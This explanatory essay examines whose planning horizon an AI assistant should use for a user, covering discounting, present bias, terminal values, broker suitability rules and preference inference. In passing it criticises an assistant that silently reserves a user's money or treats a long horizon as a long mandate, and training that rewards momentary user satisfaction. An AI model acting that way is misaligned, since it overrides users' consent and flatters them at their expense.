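# Whose time horizon an AI assistant should plan over when serving a user

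## What a planning horizon is and why the choice changes an assistant's plan

A planning horizon is how far into the future an AI assistant counts consequences when it chooses a plan. The horizon can change the best answer when someone asks how to spend a windfall, whether to retrain or when to sell a house. The user may name a horizon, but might endorse a different one after thinking it over. If the assistant has neither to go on, it defaults to whatever horizon its training produced. Which of these should govern is an open question, and economics, philosophy, law and AI research all bear on it.

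A user might ask an assistant whether to take $20,000 in six months or $100,000 in ten years. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) put this choice to 30 language models, sometimes raising the larger sum to $300,000 or $500,000. With the same payments on offer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment 3% of the time when the prompt set a five-year horizon and every time when it set a ten-year horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0% to 100%. Both were leading models in the first half of 2026.

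### Span, weight and authority

An assistant will plan badly if it confuses three meanings of "horizon": a span of time, how much delay matters within that span, and the period for which the assistant may act.

The span is the simplest. A planner counts only the consequences that fall inside it, so one with a five-year span ignores a payment in year ten. A span need not have a fixed length. The *Planning Horizon* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook, gives the example of an agent that must reach some location. The agent does not know how many steps the trip will take, but it ignores whatever comes after arrival. A user who wants a budget "until the car is paid off" has this kind of indefinite horizon. The textbook also describes planners with no end point, such as the part of a walking robot that keeps it upright, and planners that look only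 one step ahead, which it calls greedy or myopic.

How far ahead a user looks is separate from how much weight the user gives to each point in that period. Two users may both care about the next ten years, but one may count year ten as heavily as tomorrow while the other counts it only a fifth as much. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise distinguish the "time horizon", the moment at which the agent assesses outcomes, from "temporal preference", the degree to which it values outcomes differently depending on when they occur.

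An assistant's authority depends on the user's mandate, meaning what the user has authorised it to do, with which resources and for how long. Someone who asks about the $100,000 wants advice that looks ten years ahead, though the conversation may last only ten minutes. Someone else may have the assistant manage the household bills for ten years but tell it to look no further ahead than each month's balance. An assistant that is asked to "think about my retirement" and starts managing the user's affairs until retirement has mistaken a long planning horizon for a long mandate.

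AI researchers also use "time horizon" in an unrelated sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the term for the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs.

### Discount factors and the effective horizon

Economists usually account for delay with exponential discounting, which multiplies value by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for each period of delay. With a yearly factor δ, a sum A that arrives in t years is worth A × δᵗ today. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the method to an article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Economists adopted it quickly because it was simple, although Samuelson had called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way and had denied that it had any connection with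 welfare. The formula's long use is therefore poor evidence that an assistant should use it to discount a user's future.

For the user in the example, waiting is better if 100,000 × δ¹⁰ exceeds 20,000. This requires δ¹⁰ to be above 0.2, so δ must be above about 0.851. That is equivalent to discounting the future at an annual interest rate below about 17.5%.

Computer scientists who train software agents by reward write the same factor as γ and often convert it into a length of time, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so an endless yearly income, discounted at γ, is worth as much as that many years of the same income with no discounting. When γ is close to 1, a small change in it changes the horizon a great deal. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) pairs a factor of 0.5 with a horizon of 2 steps, 0.969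 with 32 and 0.998 with 512. The figures for the running example are as follows.

| Yearly discount factor | Effective horizon | Worth today of $100,000 in ten years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 years | about $10,700 | $20,000 now |
| 0.851 | 6.7 years | about $20,000 | indifferent |
| 0.90 | 10 years | about $34,900 | wait |
| 0.95 | 20 years | about $59,900 | wait |

A user with an effective horizon of 6.7 years can be on the point of waiting ten years for a payment because an effective horizon is not a cut-off. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes it as a point "far beyond which rewards are neglected", so rewards moderately beyond it still count. At a discount factor of 0.851, about a third of the total weight lies beyond 6.7 years, and the ten-year payment keeps a fifth of its value. A planner that stopped counting at 6.7 years would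 value the same payment at zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon differently, as a span long enough to hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. With that fraction at 5%, the same user has a horizon of 19 years. When a user says "I think about seven years ahead", an assistant has to work out whether the user means a cut-off or a gradual fading, because the recommendation can depend on it.

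Looking further ahead can also change the best choice and then change it back. Samiei and colleagues give two small decision problems. In the first, the agent can take 10 points at once or reach a jackpot of 200 four steps later, and the best choice switches to the jackpot once, at a discount factor (γ) between 0.4 and 0.5. In the second, the agent can take 10 points at once or follow a path that pays nothing, then 50, then minus 50. It should take the 10 points at discount factors of 0.2 and below, the other path from 0.3 to 0.7, and the 10 points again from 0.8 upwards. In the middle range, the gain still counts for a good deal and the later loss counts for less. Many household decisions, including loans, also involve a gain followed by a loss. An assistant that extends a user's horizon from a month to a year may therefore recommend a loan that it would have rejected over either a month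 or five years.

A patient person can also discount steeply. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for preferring to have well-being sooner, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will arrive. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, note that a perfectly patient person should still discount a promised payment by the risk of losing it. Suppose the user sees a 15% chance each year that whoever owes the $100,000 will go bankrupt. The chance that the money arrives is then 0.85¹⁰, a little under 20%, so the $20,000 is narrowly the better choice even for someone with no impatience.

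An assistant's limited knowledge can also make a shorter plan sensible. *POMRL* (2022) studies agents that must estimate how the world works from limited data. It defines the best effective planning horizon as the one that gives the smallest loss when the agent plans with its flawed model and the plan is judged by how it does in the real world. When data are scarce, that horizon is shorter than the one over which the results count. An assistant with weak forecasts may therefore have good reason to plan fewer years in detail than the user cares about, but it should plan further ahead as its forecasts improve.

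The rest of the example also assumes that the user cannot borrow against the later payment, and that the dollar figures stand in for how much good the money would do at each date. Ericson and Laibson quote the economist Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that anyone able to borrow and lend freely at some interest rate must value future money at that rate, however impatient they are about their own well-being. If the user could borrow against the later payment at 8%, they could raise about $46,000 today. Even a very impatient person should then choose the later payment, so the puzzle about horizons would not arise.

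### Why one person has more than one horizon

Under exponential discounting, delaying two payments by the same length of time never changes which one a person prefers, so a plan made today still looks right when its date arrives. People's choices often break this rule. Frederick and colleagues describe people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but who take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

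Hyperbolic discounting can describe this pattern. In the psychologist James Mazur's version, V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of an amount A received after a delay D, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. V falls quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. With delays measured in years, the user in the example waits only if k is below 0.4. Someone with k = 0.8 values the later payment at about $11,100 and takes the $20,000. But if both payments were two years further away, the same person would value the smaller at about $7,700 and the larger at about $9,400, and would plan to wait.

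The evidence for declining discount rates is strong over short delays and weaker over long ones. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, people said how much they would need later to match $15 now. Their median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But when Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies and set aside those with horizons of a year or less, the decline disappeared. They also report that people discount small sums much more steeply than large ones. At Thaler's 19% rate, the user would take the $20,000, but that rate comes from a question about $15 and probably overstates how steeply anyone would discount $100,000.

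Economists more often use a simpler form with two parameters. It leaves the present at full weight, multiplies everything later by a factor β, and on top of that applies the ordinary factor δ for each period of delay:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is well-being now and u₁, u₂ and so on are well-being in later periods. When β is below 1, the person has present bias, an extra weight on what happens now. If β = 0.6 and δ = 1, a person offered $1,000 now or $1,500 in a year values the later sum at 0.6 × $1,500 = $900 and takes the $1,000. If both payments are moved a year further away, β applies to both, and the person prefers the later sum because it is worth $900 against $600. When the year is up, the person will switch back to the $1,000 if they still discount in the same way. That is an assumption, since in most experiments people answer both questions on the same day.

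The same thing can happen with the $20,000. Suppose the user has a β of 0.6 and a yearly δ of 0.87. Faced with the choice today, she values $100,000 in ten years at about $14,900, so she takes the $20,000. A year earlier, she would have valued the $20,000 at about $10,400 and the $100,000 at about $13,000, and planned to wait. With the same β and any δ between about 0.851 and 0.896, she plans in advance to wait but takes the $20,000 on the day, so there are two correct answers to what her horizon is.

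Whether a user knows she is present-biased can affect which plans she accepts. Ericson and Laibson call a person naive if she expects to have no present bias in future, and sophisticated if she predicts it correctly. A sophisticated user may want to restrict her own later choices. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) studies savers who can hold an asset that takes a full period to sell, which keeps them from spending the money on impulse. A naive user sees no point in such a restriction and might refuse it if the assistant offered.

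A reversal does not prove that the earlier view was right, or even that the person's preferences conflict. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" implies a mistake. In some models, a person with one stable set of preferences behaves the same way because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Uncertainty about the risk of losing a payment can also make discount rates fall with delay. An assistant that sees a user take the early money cannot tell from that choice alone which explanation is true.

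### Three candidates for the assistant's horizon

Suppose this user, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.87, tells the assistant: "I'm only planning for the next five years."

Her stated horizon is the span she gives in words. If the assistant treats five years as a cut-off, the $100,000 falls outside it, and the assistant should recommend the $20,000 and help her use it within that time. The answer is less obvious if she cares about the position she will be in when the five years end. The value a plan assigns to that final position is called its terminal value. By her own long-run factor, a claim to $100,000 payable five years later would be worth about $49,800 to her at that point, or about $24,800 today before any present bias. Counting that value would change the recommendation to waiting if the assistant also left out her present bias. The assistant can't tell from "five years" alone whether she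 wants it to count the terminal value or leave out her present bias.

Her reflective horizon is the span she would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. If she then stopped giving extra weight to the present, she would compare $24,800 with $20,000, and the assistant should help her wait. Reflection can also shorten a horizon. If a user remembered a $20,000 debt at 25% interest, which would grow to about $186,000 over ten years unpaid, she would have a good reason to take the money now.

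The assistant's own horizon is the span or time preference that the model applies when the user's is missing or set aside. In the experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, when prompts stated no horizon, GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment 88% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 94% of the time. Based on these results, either model would probably tell a user who mentioned no horizon to wait.

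Training may also push models toward shorter horizons. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely heavily on people's immediate ratings of replies, which reward whatever satisfies the user in the moment. They call for developers to make explicit whose welfare a model serves and "over what horizon". They are concerned with how months of everyday use affect people's skills, relationships and independence, so their argument does not contradict the finding that these models were patient about money. A model could recommend the ten-year payment and still do a user's homework in a way that teaches her little.

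For this user, the reflective horizon and the two models' default both favor waiting, but only the reflective horizon depends on her. The models would apply the same default to a 35-year-old and an 85-year-old who asked the same question without mentioning a horizon or their age.

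## Following the horizon the user states

The simplest way to make a plan depend on the user is to ask how far ahead she wants to look and keep to her answer. Brokers in the United States already have to take a customer's horizon into account. But even an assistant that follows a stated horizon exactly has to decide how much the user's position at the end of it is worth, which requires a judgement about the period afterwards, which she did not mention.

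A user who has left her job to retrain has $12,000, expects no other income for a year, and asks an assistant to make the best of the money over twelve months. Her horizon determines which consequences count. A $400 laptop that will last the year is a better choice than a $900 one that will last five, because the plan doesn't cover years two to five. The horizon also rules out some options, such as an eighteen-month diploma. Finally, it sets when the assistant should stop, since she hasn't asked it to manage her money after month 12.

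A stated horizon may set a deadline without limiting which later costs matter. Someone who says "I need a car by March" has limited the options to cars she can get by then, but she hasn't suggested that repair bills in April don't matter. An assistant that ignored costs after March might recommend the cheapest car that would last until then.

### Deadlines, fixed spans and rolling spans

A deadline such as "by March" sets when something has to be finished, but usually leaves open how much the consequences after that date count. A fixed span, such as "this tax year", has a set start and end, so the time left shrinks as the year goes on. A rolling span keeps its length and moves forward. On January 1, someone who always plans a year ahead looks as far as the end of December, and on February 1 they look as far as the end of the following January.

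"The next twelve months" could mean a fixed span or a rolling one. The difference matters mostly when the assistant manages the user's budget all year, rather than writing a single plan. Suppose an annual insurance bill falls due in month 13. A fixed span would never include the bill, while a rolling span would include it from month 2, leaving eleven months to save for it.

Operators of batteries and other energy stores often plan over a rolling window. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) describe in *How long is long enough?* how the operator schedules a long window (the "planning horizon"), carries out only the first part (the "decision horizon"), then moves the window forward and makes a new schedule. An assistant could do the same with a household budget, drafting a full year's budget every month but asking the user to approve only the month ahead.

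### What is left for month 13

A fixed span creates a difficulty at its end. Suppose that each extra dollar the retraining user spends in a month does her less good than the one before. Economists often represent this by taking the logarithm of the month's spending. The planner then chooses her spending in each month, c₁ to c₁₂, to maximise

ln c₁ + ln c₂ + … + ln c₁₂

without spending more than $12,000 in total. The answer is $1,000 a month, with nothing left over. A dollar saved for month 13 adds nothing to the sum, so this planner treats saving it as waste. If the user then needs three months to find work, she has no money for any of them.

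Energy planners face the same difficulty. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, models a year of a European power system in twelve monthly steps. The system runs on renewable energy and stores some of it as hydrogen in salt caverns. Schmidt points out that, without a further condition, the planner would empty the store by the end of the year because it has no reason to keep any energy after that.

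Budgets that expire seem to have a similar effect on people. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied purchasing by the US federal government, where many agencies lose whatever they have not spent by the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times higher than the weekly average for the rest of the year, and information technology projects bought at year's end had substantially lower quality ratings. In the working-paper version, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) found neither a year-end spike in technology spending nor a drop in its quality at the one agency that could carry unused technology money into the next year. One agency is weak evidence, but the result fits their model, in which letting agencies carry money over raised welfare by up to 13%.

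The remedy is to give a terminal value to the money left after month 12. Call this sum S, and suppose it has to support the user for m more months that count as much as the first twelve. The planner adds m × ln(S/m) to the total it maximises, and the best plan becomes spending $12,000/(12 + m) a month.

| Later months the remaining money must cover (m) | Monthly spending | Left after month 12 |
|---|---|---|
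| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 1 | about $923 | about $923 |
| 3 | $800 | $2,400 |
| 6 | about $667 | $4,000 |
| 12 | $500 | $6,000 |

The assistant cannot tell from the words "twelve months" which row to use. Using the first row is as much a choice as using the others, because it assumes that she will need nothing from this money after the year ends. In the experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, GPT-5.4's choices under a five-year horizon fit the same assumption, since they gave almost no weight to a large payment the user was still owed at the end.

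Someone also has to make this choice when using standard technical fixes. Schmidt notes that models without uncertainty usually require the energy store to end the year as full as it began. Under that rule, the retraining user, who has no income, could not spend anything. Schmidt's own model lets the planner choose a starting level and applies a very large penalty for ending the year at any other level. Schmidt calls this target a "coarse approximation" of the value of stored energy after the last month and warns that it may bias the plan.

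The form of the terminal value matters as well as its size. The assistant could reach the $800 budget in the table by counting three later months, by setting a firm target of $2,400, or by giving each dollar left over a fixed value, equal to the good an extra dollar does in a month when she spends $800. These methods give different budgets if a $3,000 bill arrives on the first day and leaves her with $9,000. Counting three later months gives her $600 a month and leaves $1,800 at the end. The firm target gives her $550 a month and keeps the full $2,400. The fixed value per dollar gives her $750 a month and leaves nothing, because when she spends only $750, an extra dollar spent is worth more than a dollar saved. An assistant that asked only how much she wanted left at the end would not know which of these she would prefer after a setback.

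A cushion against surprises during the year does not solve the problem either. Schmidt's planner stockpiled energy as insurance when it could not foresee the weather beyond the current month, but not when it had perfect foresight. A household planner might likewise keep some money back for unexpected bills. But by the end of month 12 it would have no further bills to guard against, so without a terminal value it would spend the cushion too.

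A rolling span avoids the sudden stop, but the monthly budget keeps shrinking. If the assistant always spreads the remaining money evenly over the next twelve months, the user spends $1,000 in month 1, about $917 in month 2 and about $384 in month 12. She enters month 13 with about $4,200. But the plan in month 1 allotted $1,000 to every month of the year, and a user who signed a lease on that basis would soon have trouble paying the rent. The plan changes because each passing month adds a new one to the span, not because her preferences have changed or she has present bias.

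Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to settle the terminal value. Prat and colleagues give a test for whether a planning horizon is long enough. The operator of an energy store solves the problem twice, once requiring the store to end as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both solutions leave the store at the same level at the end of the decision horizon, nothing that happens after the planning horizon can change what the operator should do now. If the two levels are close, the possible loss is small. Their proof covers energy stores with known price forecasts, so for a household the test is only a rule of thumb, though a useful one. Whether the retraining user wants no reserve or six months' worth, she should cancel a gym membership she never uses, and the assistant can recommend that without asking about month 13. But she can spend $1,000 this month if she wants no reserve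 and only $667 if she wants six months' worth, so the assistant should ask how much she wants to have left before recommending an amount.

### What the rules require of financial advisers

Brokers have dealt with stated horizons for years. *2111. Suitability*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer, given their investment profile. The profile includes the "investment time horizon", along with age, finances, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. Brokers must use reasonable diligence to obtain and analyse every listed factor, unless they have documented specific reasons why one is irrelevant.

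For recommendations to retail customers, the federal Regulation Best Interest now replaces Rule 2111. The rule's text in the government's online code (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*, current to August 2026) also lists the investment time horizon as part of the customer's profile. A broker needs a reasonable basis, given that profile, to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest when it is made. Registered investment advisers work under a separate fiduciary standard and have more latitude. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats the horizon as one factor that may be important to their advice.

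In its guidance on Rule 2111, FINRA describes a time horizon as the "expected number of months, years, or decades" a customer plans to invest for a particular goal. Asking the customer is ordinarily enough, and the broker may generally rely on the answer unless there are warning signs, such as a confusing question or clear signs of diminished capacity. If the customer declines to give a piece of information, the broker can't make assumptions about it. FINRA also warns against inferring too much from a horizon, since a customer with decades to invest may still want cash at hand or dislike risk.

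FINRA's guidance is close to a rule for following the stated horizon, in which brokers ask the customer, believe the answer, and look again only when something seems wrong. An AI assistant that fills in a missing horizon with its own default is doing what FINRA told brokers not to do. The comparison has limits, because brokers recommend securities, while an assistant may plan someone's week, and few people would want to state a horizon before asking for a dinner menu. But the case for asking gets stronger as the stakes rise.

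Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, also ask clients about their time horizon, using a form. Betterment (2026), which managed about $65 billion in November 2025, says in its regulatory brochure that it asks clients for the anticipated time horizon of each goal to recommend a mix of stocks and bonds. It also asks what kind of goal each one is. Clients can accept the recommended mix or choose another.

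The answer to the second question provides much of the information needed to set a terminal value. In its June 2026 account of its method, Betterment recommends no stocks on the date of a major purchase but 56% stocks when a client reaches retirement age. It expects the first client to withdraw everything that day and the second to draw the money down over years. Two clients who both say "ten years" can therefore need different plans, depending on what happens after that date. An emergency fund has no target date, so Betterment assumes a horizon to guide saving. Clients can edit this horizon, and it does not affect the recommended investments.

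Automated tools can also get the horizon wrong by not asking the user. FINRA's *Investor Alert*, issued jointly with the SEC, warns that a tool may estimate a person's horizon from her age alone and miss that she needs some of the money in a few years to buy a home.

### Why one answer does not cover everything

The horizon a user gives for one decision may be wrong for the next. *Everything in Its Own Time* (Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports three US-wide studies in which people used different horizons for different financial decisions. In the study that covered four kinds of decision, the median horizon was shortest for spending and grew longer for saving, investing and retirement, in that order.

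*Time Horizons Vary Between Financial Decisions*, a poster by Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues, reports results from two national panels. Among 609 members of one panel, the median horizon was "next few months" for spending and "next few years" for saving. Among 1,214 members of the other, it was "5-10 years" for saving and spending taken together and "more than 10 years" for retirement. So if a user says "I only think a few months ahead" while an assistant is drawing up their grocery budget, the assistant has learned very little about how to plan for their pension. Similarly, under FINRA's guidance, a customer may have different horizons for different accounts, and a firm can't use the horizon of one account to justify a recommendation for another.

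The design of the question also affects the horizon people report. In *Question Design Matters*, Zimmerman, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2026) asked 5,175 people, from a panel designed to represent the US population, which period was most important in planning their saving and spending. They randomly varied the answer options. One group saw options from "less than a week" to "longer than the next year", and another from "the next year or less" to "longer than 20 years". In their regression results, about 17% of the first group and 71% of the second reported a horizon of more than a year, a difference of 54 percentage points. Among people who first wrote an answer in their own words, the share was about 37%.

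Differences of this size can change advice. Zimmerman and colleagues give the example of a firm whose questionnaire could recommend only bonds to someone with a horizon of 4.5 years, but 40% stocks to someone with a horizon of 5.5 years. One of their interpretations is that people form a horizon when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already had in mind. If so, an assistant that offers the options "this week, this month or this year" is partly choosing the horizon it then treats as the user's.

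They suggest asking about goals first and working out the horizon from them. They knew of no robo-adviser that did this, but thought language models might make it possible. The idea is untested, though it seems sensible for an assistant that can hold a conversation. The retraining user is more likely to mention her course and her job search if the assistant asks "What is this money for, and when will you need it?" than if it asks "What is your planning horizon?", which she might answer with a round number.

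### The case for taking the user at her word

Consent is the most obvious reason to follow a stated horizon. The retraining user agreed to a twelve-month plan. If the assistant quietly reserves $2,400 for a job search she never mentioned, it cuts her budget by a fifth for a purpose she has not approved. She has not explicitly agreed to end the year with nothing either, so her consent to the plan does not settle the terminal value. The assistant should therefore ask her about it rather than build its own answer into the budget.

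Following the stated horizon also makes the assistant more predictable. A user who asks for a twelve-month budget can check whether it covers twelve months, but she can't easily check one that reflects the assistant's unstated view about her life in five years, and she may not realise why it seems so tight.

A shorter horizon also limits the information the assistant needs. A twelve-month budget requires her rent, bills and course fees. A plan for the rest of her life would require facts about her health and family, and guesses about how long she will live. Betterment, for example, bases its recommended investment mix on the date for a major purchase, but on remaining life expectancy for retirement income. The longer plan gives the assistant more sensitive information to store and more opportunity to misuse or leak it, and someone who asks for help with the next year has not obviously agreed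 to that.

The main objection is that people set horizons without knowing what lies beyond them. The retraining user may not know that money she withdraws from a retirement account in month 3 will bring a tax bill in month 14. If she chose twelve months without knowing about the bill, following her horizon serves her poorly. The survey by Zimmerman and colleagues gives this objection some support, since participants generally thought that their own planning horizons should be longer. But it doesn't show which longer horizon they would choose, or whether they would keep to it once they saw what it cost them each month.

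An assistant can meet much of this objection by telling the user about the bill and leaving the decision to her. SEC staff recommended something similar for robo-advisers in February 2017 guidance, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). They suggested alerting clients whose answers seem inconsistent so they can reconsider. If a client picks a portfolio other than the recommended one, they said, the adviser should consider explaining why another might suit the client's goals better. Betterment similarly lets clients use a slider to move away from the recommended mix and describes what they may gain or lose by doing so.

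To inform the user, the assistant has to look past her horizon, which weakens the privacy argument a little. But it need not look far. It can check what it already knows for large costs just after the end date, mention them once, and still optimise only over the period she chose. It should word this carefully, because the options people are offered easily sway their answers. With the retraining user, it could do most of this by asking one open question about how she will pay the rent in month 13. If she has a job waiting, or is moving in with her sister, the plan to spend every dollar by month 12 may be right.

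## Inferring a horizon from what the user does

People often ask for help without saying how far ahead they want to plan. If an assistant can see a user's purchases, calendar or messages, her past choices may show how much she cares about later consequences. But a choice depends both on what the options are worth to her and on how much delay matters to her, and the assistant sees only the choice.

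Suppose the retraining user has evening study sessions in her calendar. One Thursday, she asks the assistant to cancel that night's session so she can have the evening off. The assistant is planning the rest of her course and has to decide whether to protect her study time or give her more free evenings.

### From one choice to a set of explanations

Bayesian inverse planning uses a model of how people turn values into choices to infer a person's values from their choices. The assistant lists possible explanations for the user's choice and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before considering the evidence. Let a be the value of the evening off to the user, b the value of the later benefit of studying, and w the weight she gives to later benefits. If w is 1, later benefits count as much as immediate ones.

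The next step is a model of noisy choice. Someone who never slipped would take the evening off whenever a exceeds w·b. Real people are less regular, so the model only makes that choice more likely as the gap grows:

P(evening off) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(a − w·b)))

The parameter α sets how reliably she picks the option she values more at that moment. At α = 0 she chooses at random. To get the posterior probabilities, the assistant observes her choice, multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of that choice under that explanation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table starts from three equally likely explanations and sets α at 0.1.

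| Explanation | a | b | w | Chance of taking the evening off | Posterior after one evening off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives later benefits half weight | 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 73% | 49% |
| She values free evenings highly | 110 | 100 | 1 | 73% | 49% |
| She slipped | 60 | 100 | 1 | 2% | 1% |

One cancelled session almost rules out a slip, but the other two explanations remain equally likely, even after a hundred cancelled sessions, because the gap between a and w·b is 10 in both. Yet a patient adviser, who counts later benefits in full, would recommend studying if the first explanation is true, because 100 is more than 60, and taking the evening off if the second is true, because 110 is more than 100.

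A different kind of choice could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the college offers extra credit that raises the later benefit of studying from 100 to 120. The chance that she takes the evening off falls to 27% under the second explanation but only to 50% under the first, where she gives later benefits half weight and so reacts less to a change in them. The assistant can use this test only if it knows that the credit is worth 20 to her and that it does not change how much she enjoys a free evening.

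### What a detour can reveal

A sequence of actions can carry more information than a single choice. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) applied inverse planning to people who discount hyperbolically and so make plans that they later abandon. Their simulated agents walk through a small grid of streets to eat at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. Each place gives some satisfaction on arrival and some a step later, so an agent close to a donut store can be very tempted by it even if the cafe is better overall.

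Alice is a naive planner. She assumes her preferences won't change along the way, so she takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is a sophisticated planner. She predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

The program learns more about Alice from her route than from her meal. If she had simply wanted a donut, she could have gone to the branch nearer her starting point, so the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, but not so much more that she could walk past the store without stopping. The program jointly estimates her values, her beliefs, the noise in her choices, how steeply she discounts and which kind of planner she is. It has to consider beliefs because Beth's detour could be explained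 by her heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then tested whether people draw the same conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the agent go to the cafe twice gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, participants had no such history and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. Both the participants and the program favored false beliefs or ordinary preferences over time inconsistency as explanations. An assistant that meets a user for the first time should probably be just as slow to conclude that she is present-biased.

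In the third experiment, 50 participants saw an agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of participants agreed. A program that didn't allow for time inconsistency would have inferred a preference for donuts. This is weak support, because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so participants may have been evenly split. The experiments also compared the program with onlookers, who could not check what a fictional agent really wanted. "Preferred" here means the option with more total satisfaction when delay is ignored. Someone who thought the agent's wishes at the door of the donut store were just as genuine could accept all the program's estimates and still reject its conclusion about the cafe.

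### Why a longer record may not settle it

The tie between the two explanations of the cancelled session is an example of the identification problem in economics, in which different combinations of values and discounting produce exactly the same behavior. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves a general version for sophisticated planners. For any present-bias factor β and any discount factor δ, some set of values reproduces the person's choices perfectly, even if the economist knows how likely she is to pick each option in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behavior, reports that economists often avoid the problem by treating the discount factor as known.

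Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities. The college credit is an example of what economists call an exclusion restriction, because it changes the future without changing what the options are worth today. Abbring and colleagues show that two such restrictions usually leave only a limited number of pairs of β and δ, but the data still determine the product βδ much more precisely than either factor alone. That imprecision matters for long plans. A user with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.87 gives a payoff one year away a weight of 0.522, and so does a user with no present bias (β = 1) and δ = 0.522. Both would make the same choices between today and next year, but the first would value $100,000 in ten years at about $14,900 today, and the second at about $150.

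Everyday purchases seem to contain little information about time preference. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) tests discount factors from 0.95 to 1 on the shopping records of households whose purchases fit its model, and finds each factor consistent with the purchases of a similarly high share of them. An assistant with years of grocery receipts might therefore be unable to tell a user with an effective horizon of 20 periods from one who doesn't discount the future at all.

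A fitted discount factor can also depend on which choices the assistant saw. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) discuss how to build AI systems for organisations with a legal duty of loyalty and care to the people they serve. They warn that because people discount hyperbolically, a single discount factor fitted to a person's behaviour may be an artefact of the method rather than something the person holds. Suppose someone follows Mazur's hyperbolic formula with k = 0.8. An assistant that fitted an exponential factor to her choices about next year would get 0.56, with an effective horizon of a little over two years. If it used her choices about ten years ahead, it would get 0.80 and an effective horizon of about five years, even though her preferences were the same.

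Benthall and Shekman also suggest that an adviser could learn a person's values while assuming one level of patience, then use the same values to advise her while assuming a higher level. This is attractive because it would correct for her impatience without changing her goals, but the values learned this way may not be good enough to base that advice on.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example of a user who joins a gym but then doesn't exercise. She values joining at −1, exercising at −16, and the benefit one step after exercising at 30, and she weights anything t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she joins. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

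Suppose a second naive user has exactly the same discounting. She gets 1 from the pleasure of signing up, loses 1 if she exercises and gains nothing from it later. As with the first user, joining is worth 1 to her beforehand and exercising is worth −1 once she is there, so the two will behave identically however long the assistant watches. But if the assistant counts later consequences in full, the first user should exercise, for a total of 13, and the second should not, because exercise would reduce her total from 1 to 0.

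Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any setting with a fixed end, if the adviser discounts the next step differently from the user, even unlimited data leave the user's values too ambiguous to determine the adviser's best plan. This is true even if the adviser knows exactly how she discounts, because her behavior shows the discounted total value of each course of action but not how much of it comes now and how much comes later.

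Seeing how people act on the same values under different conditions can help an assistant infer a horizon. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can recover someone's values, up to a constant, from behavior under two known discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts who share the same goals but whose discount factors are unknown. In its tests with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors fitted the behavior. This approach might suit a hospital, where doctors want the same outcome for a patient but differ in how soon they take the patient off a ventilator. But a personal assistant usually has one user, and it can't assume that her friends share her values.

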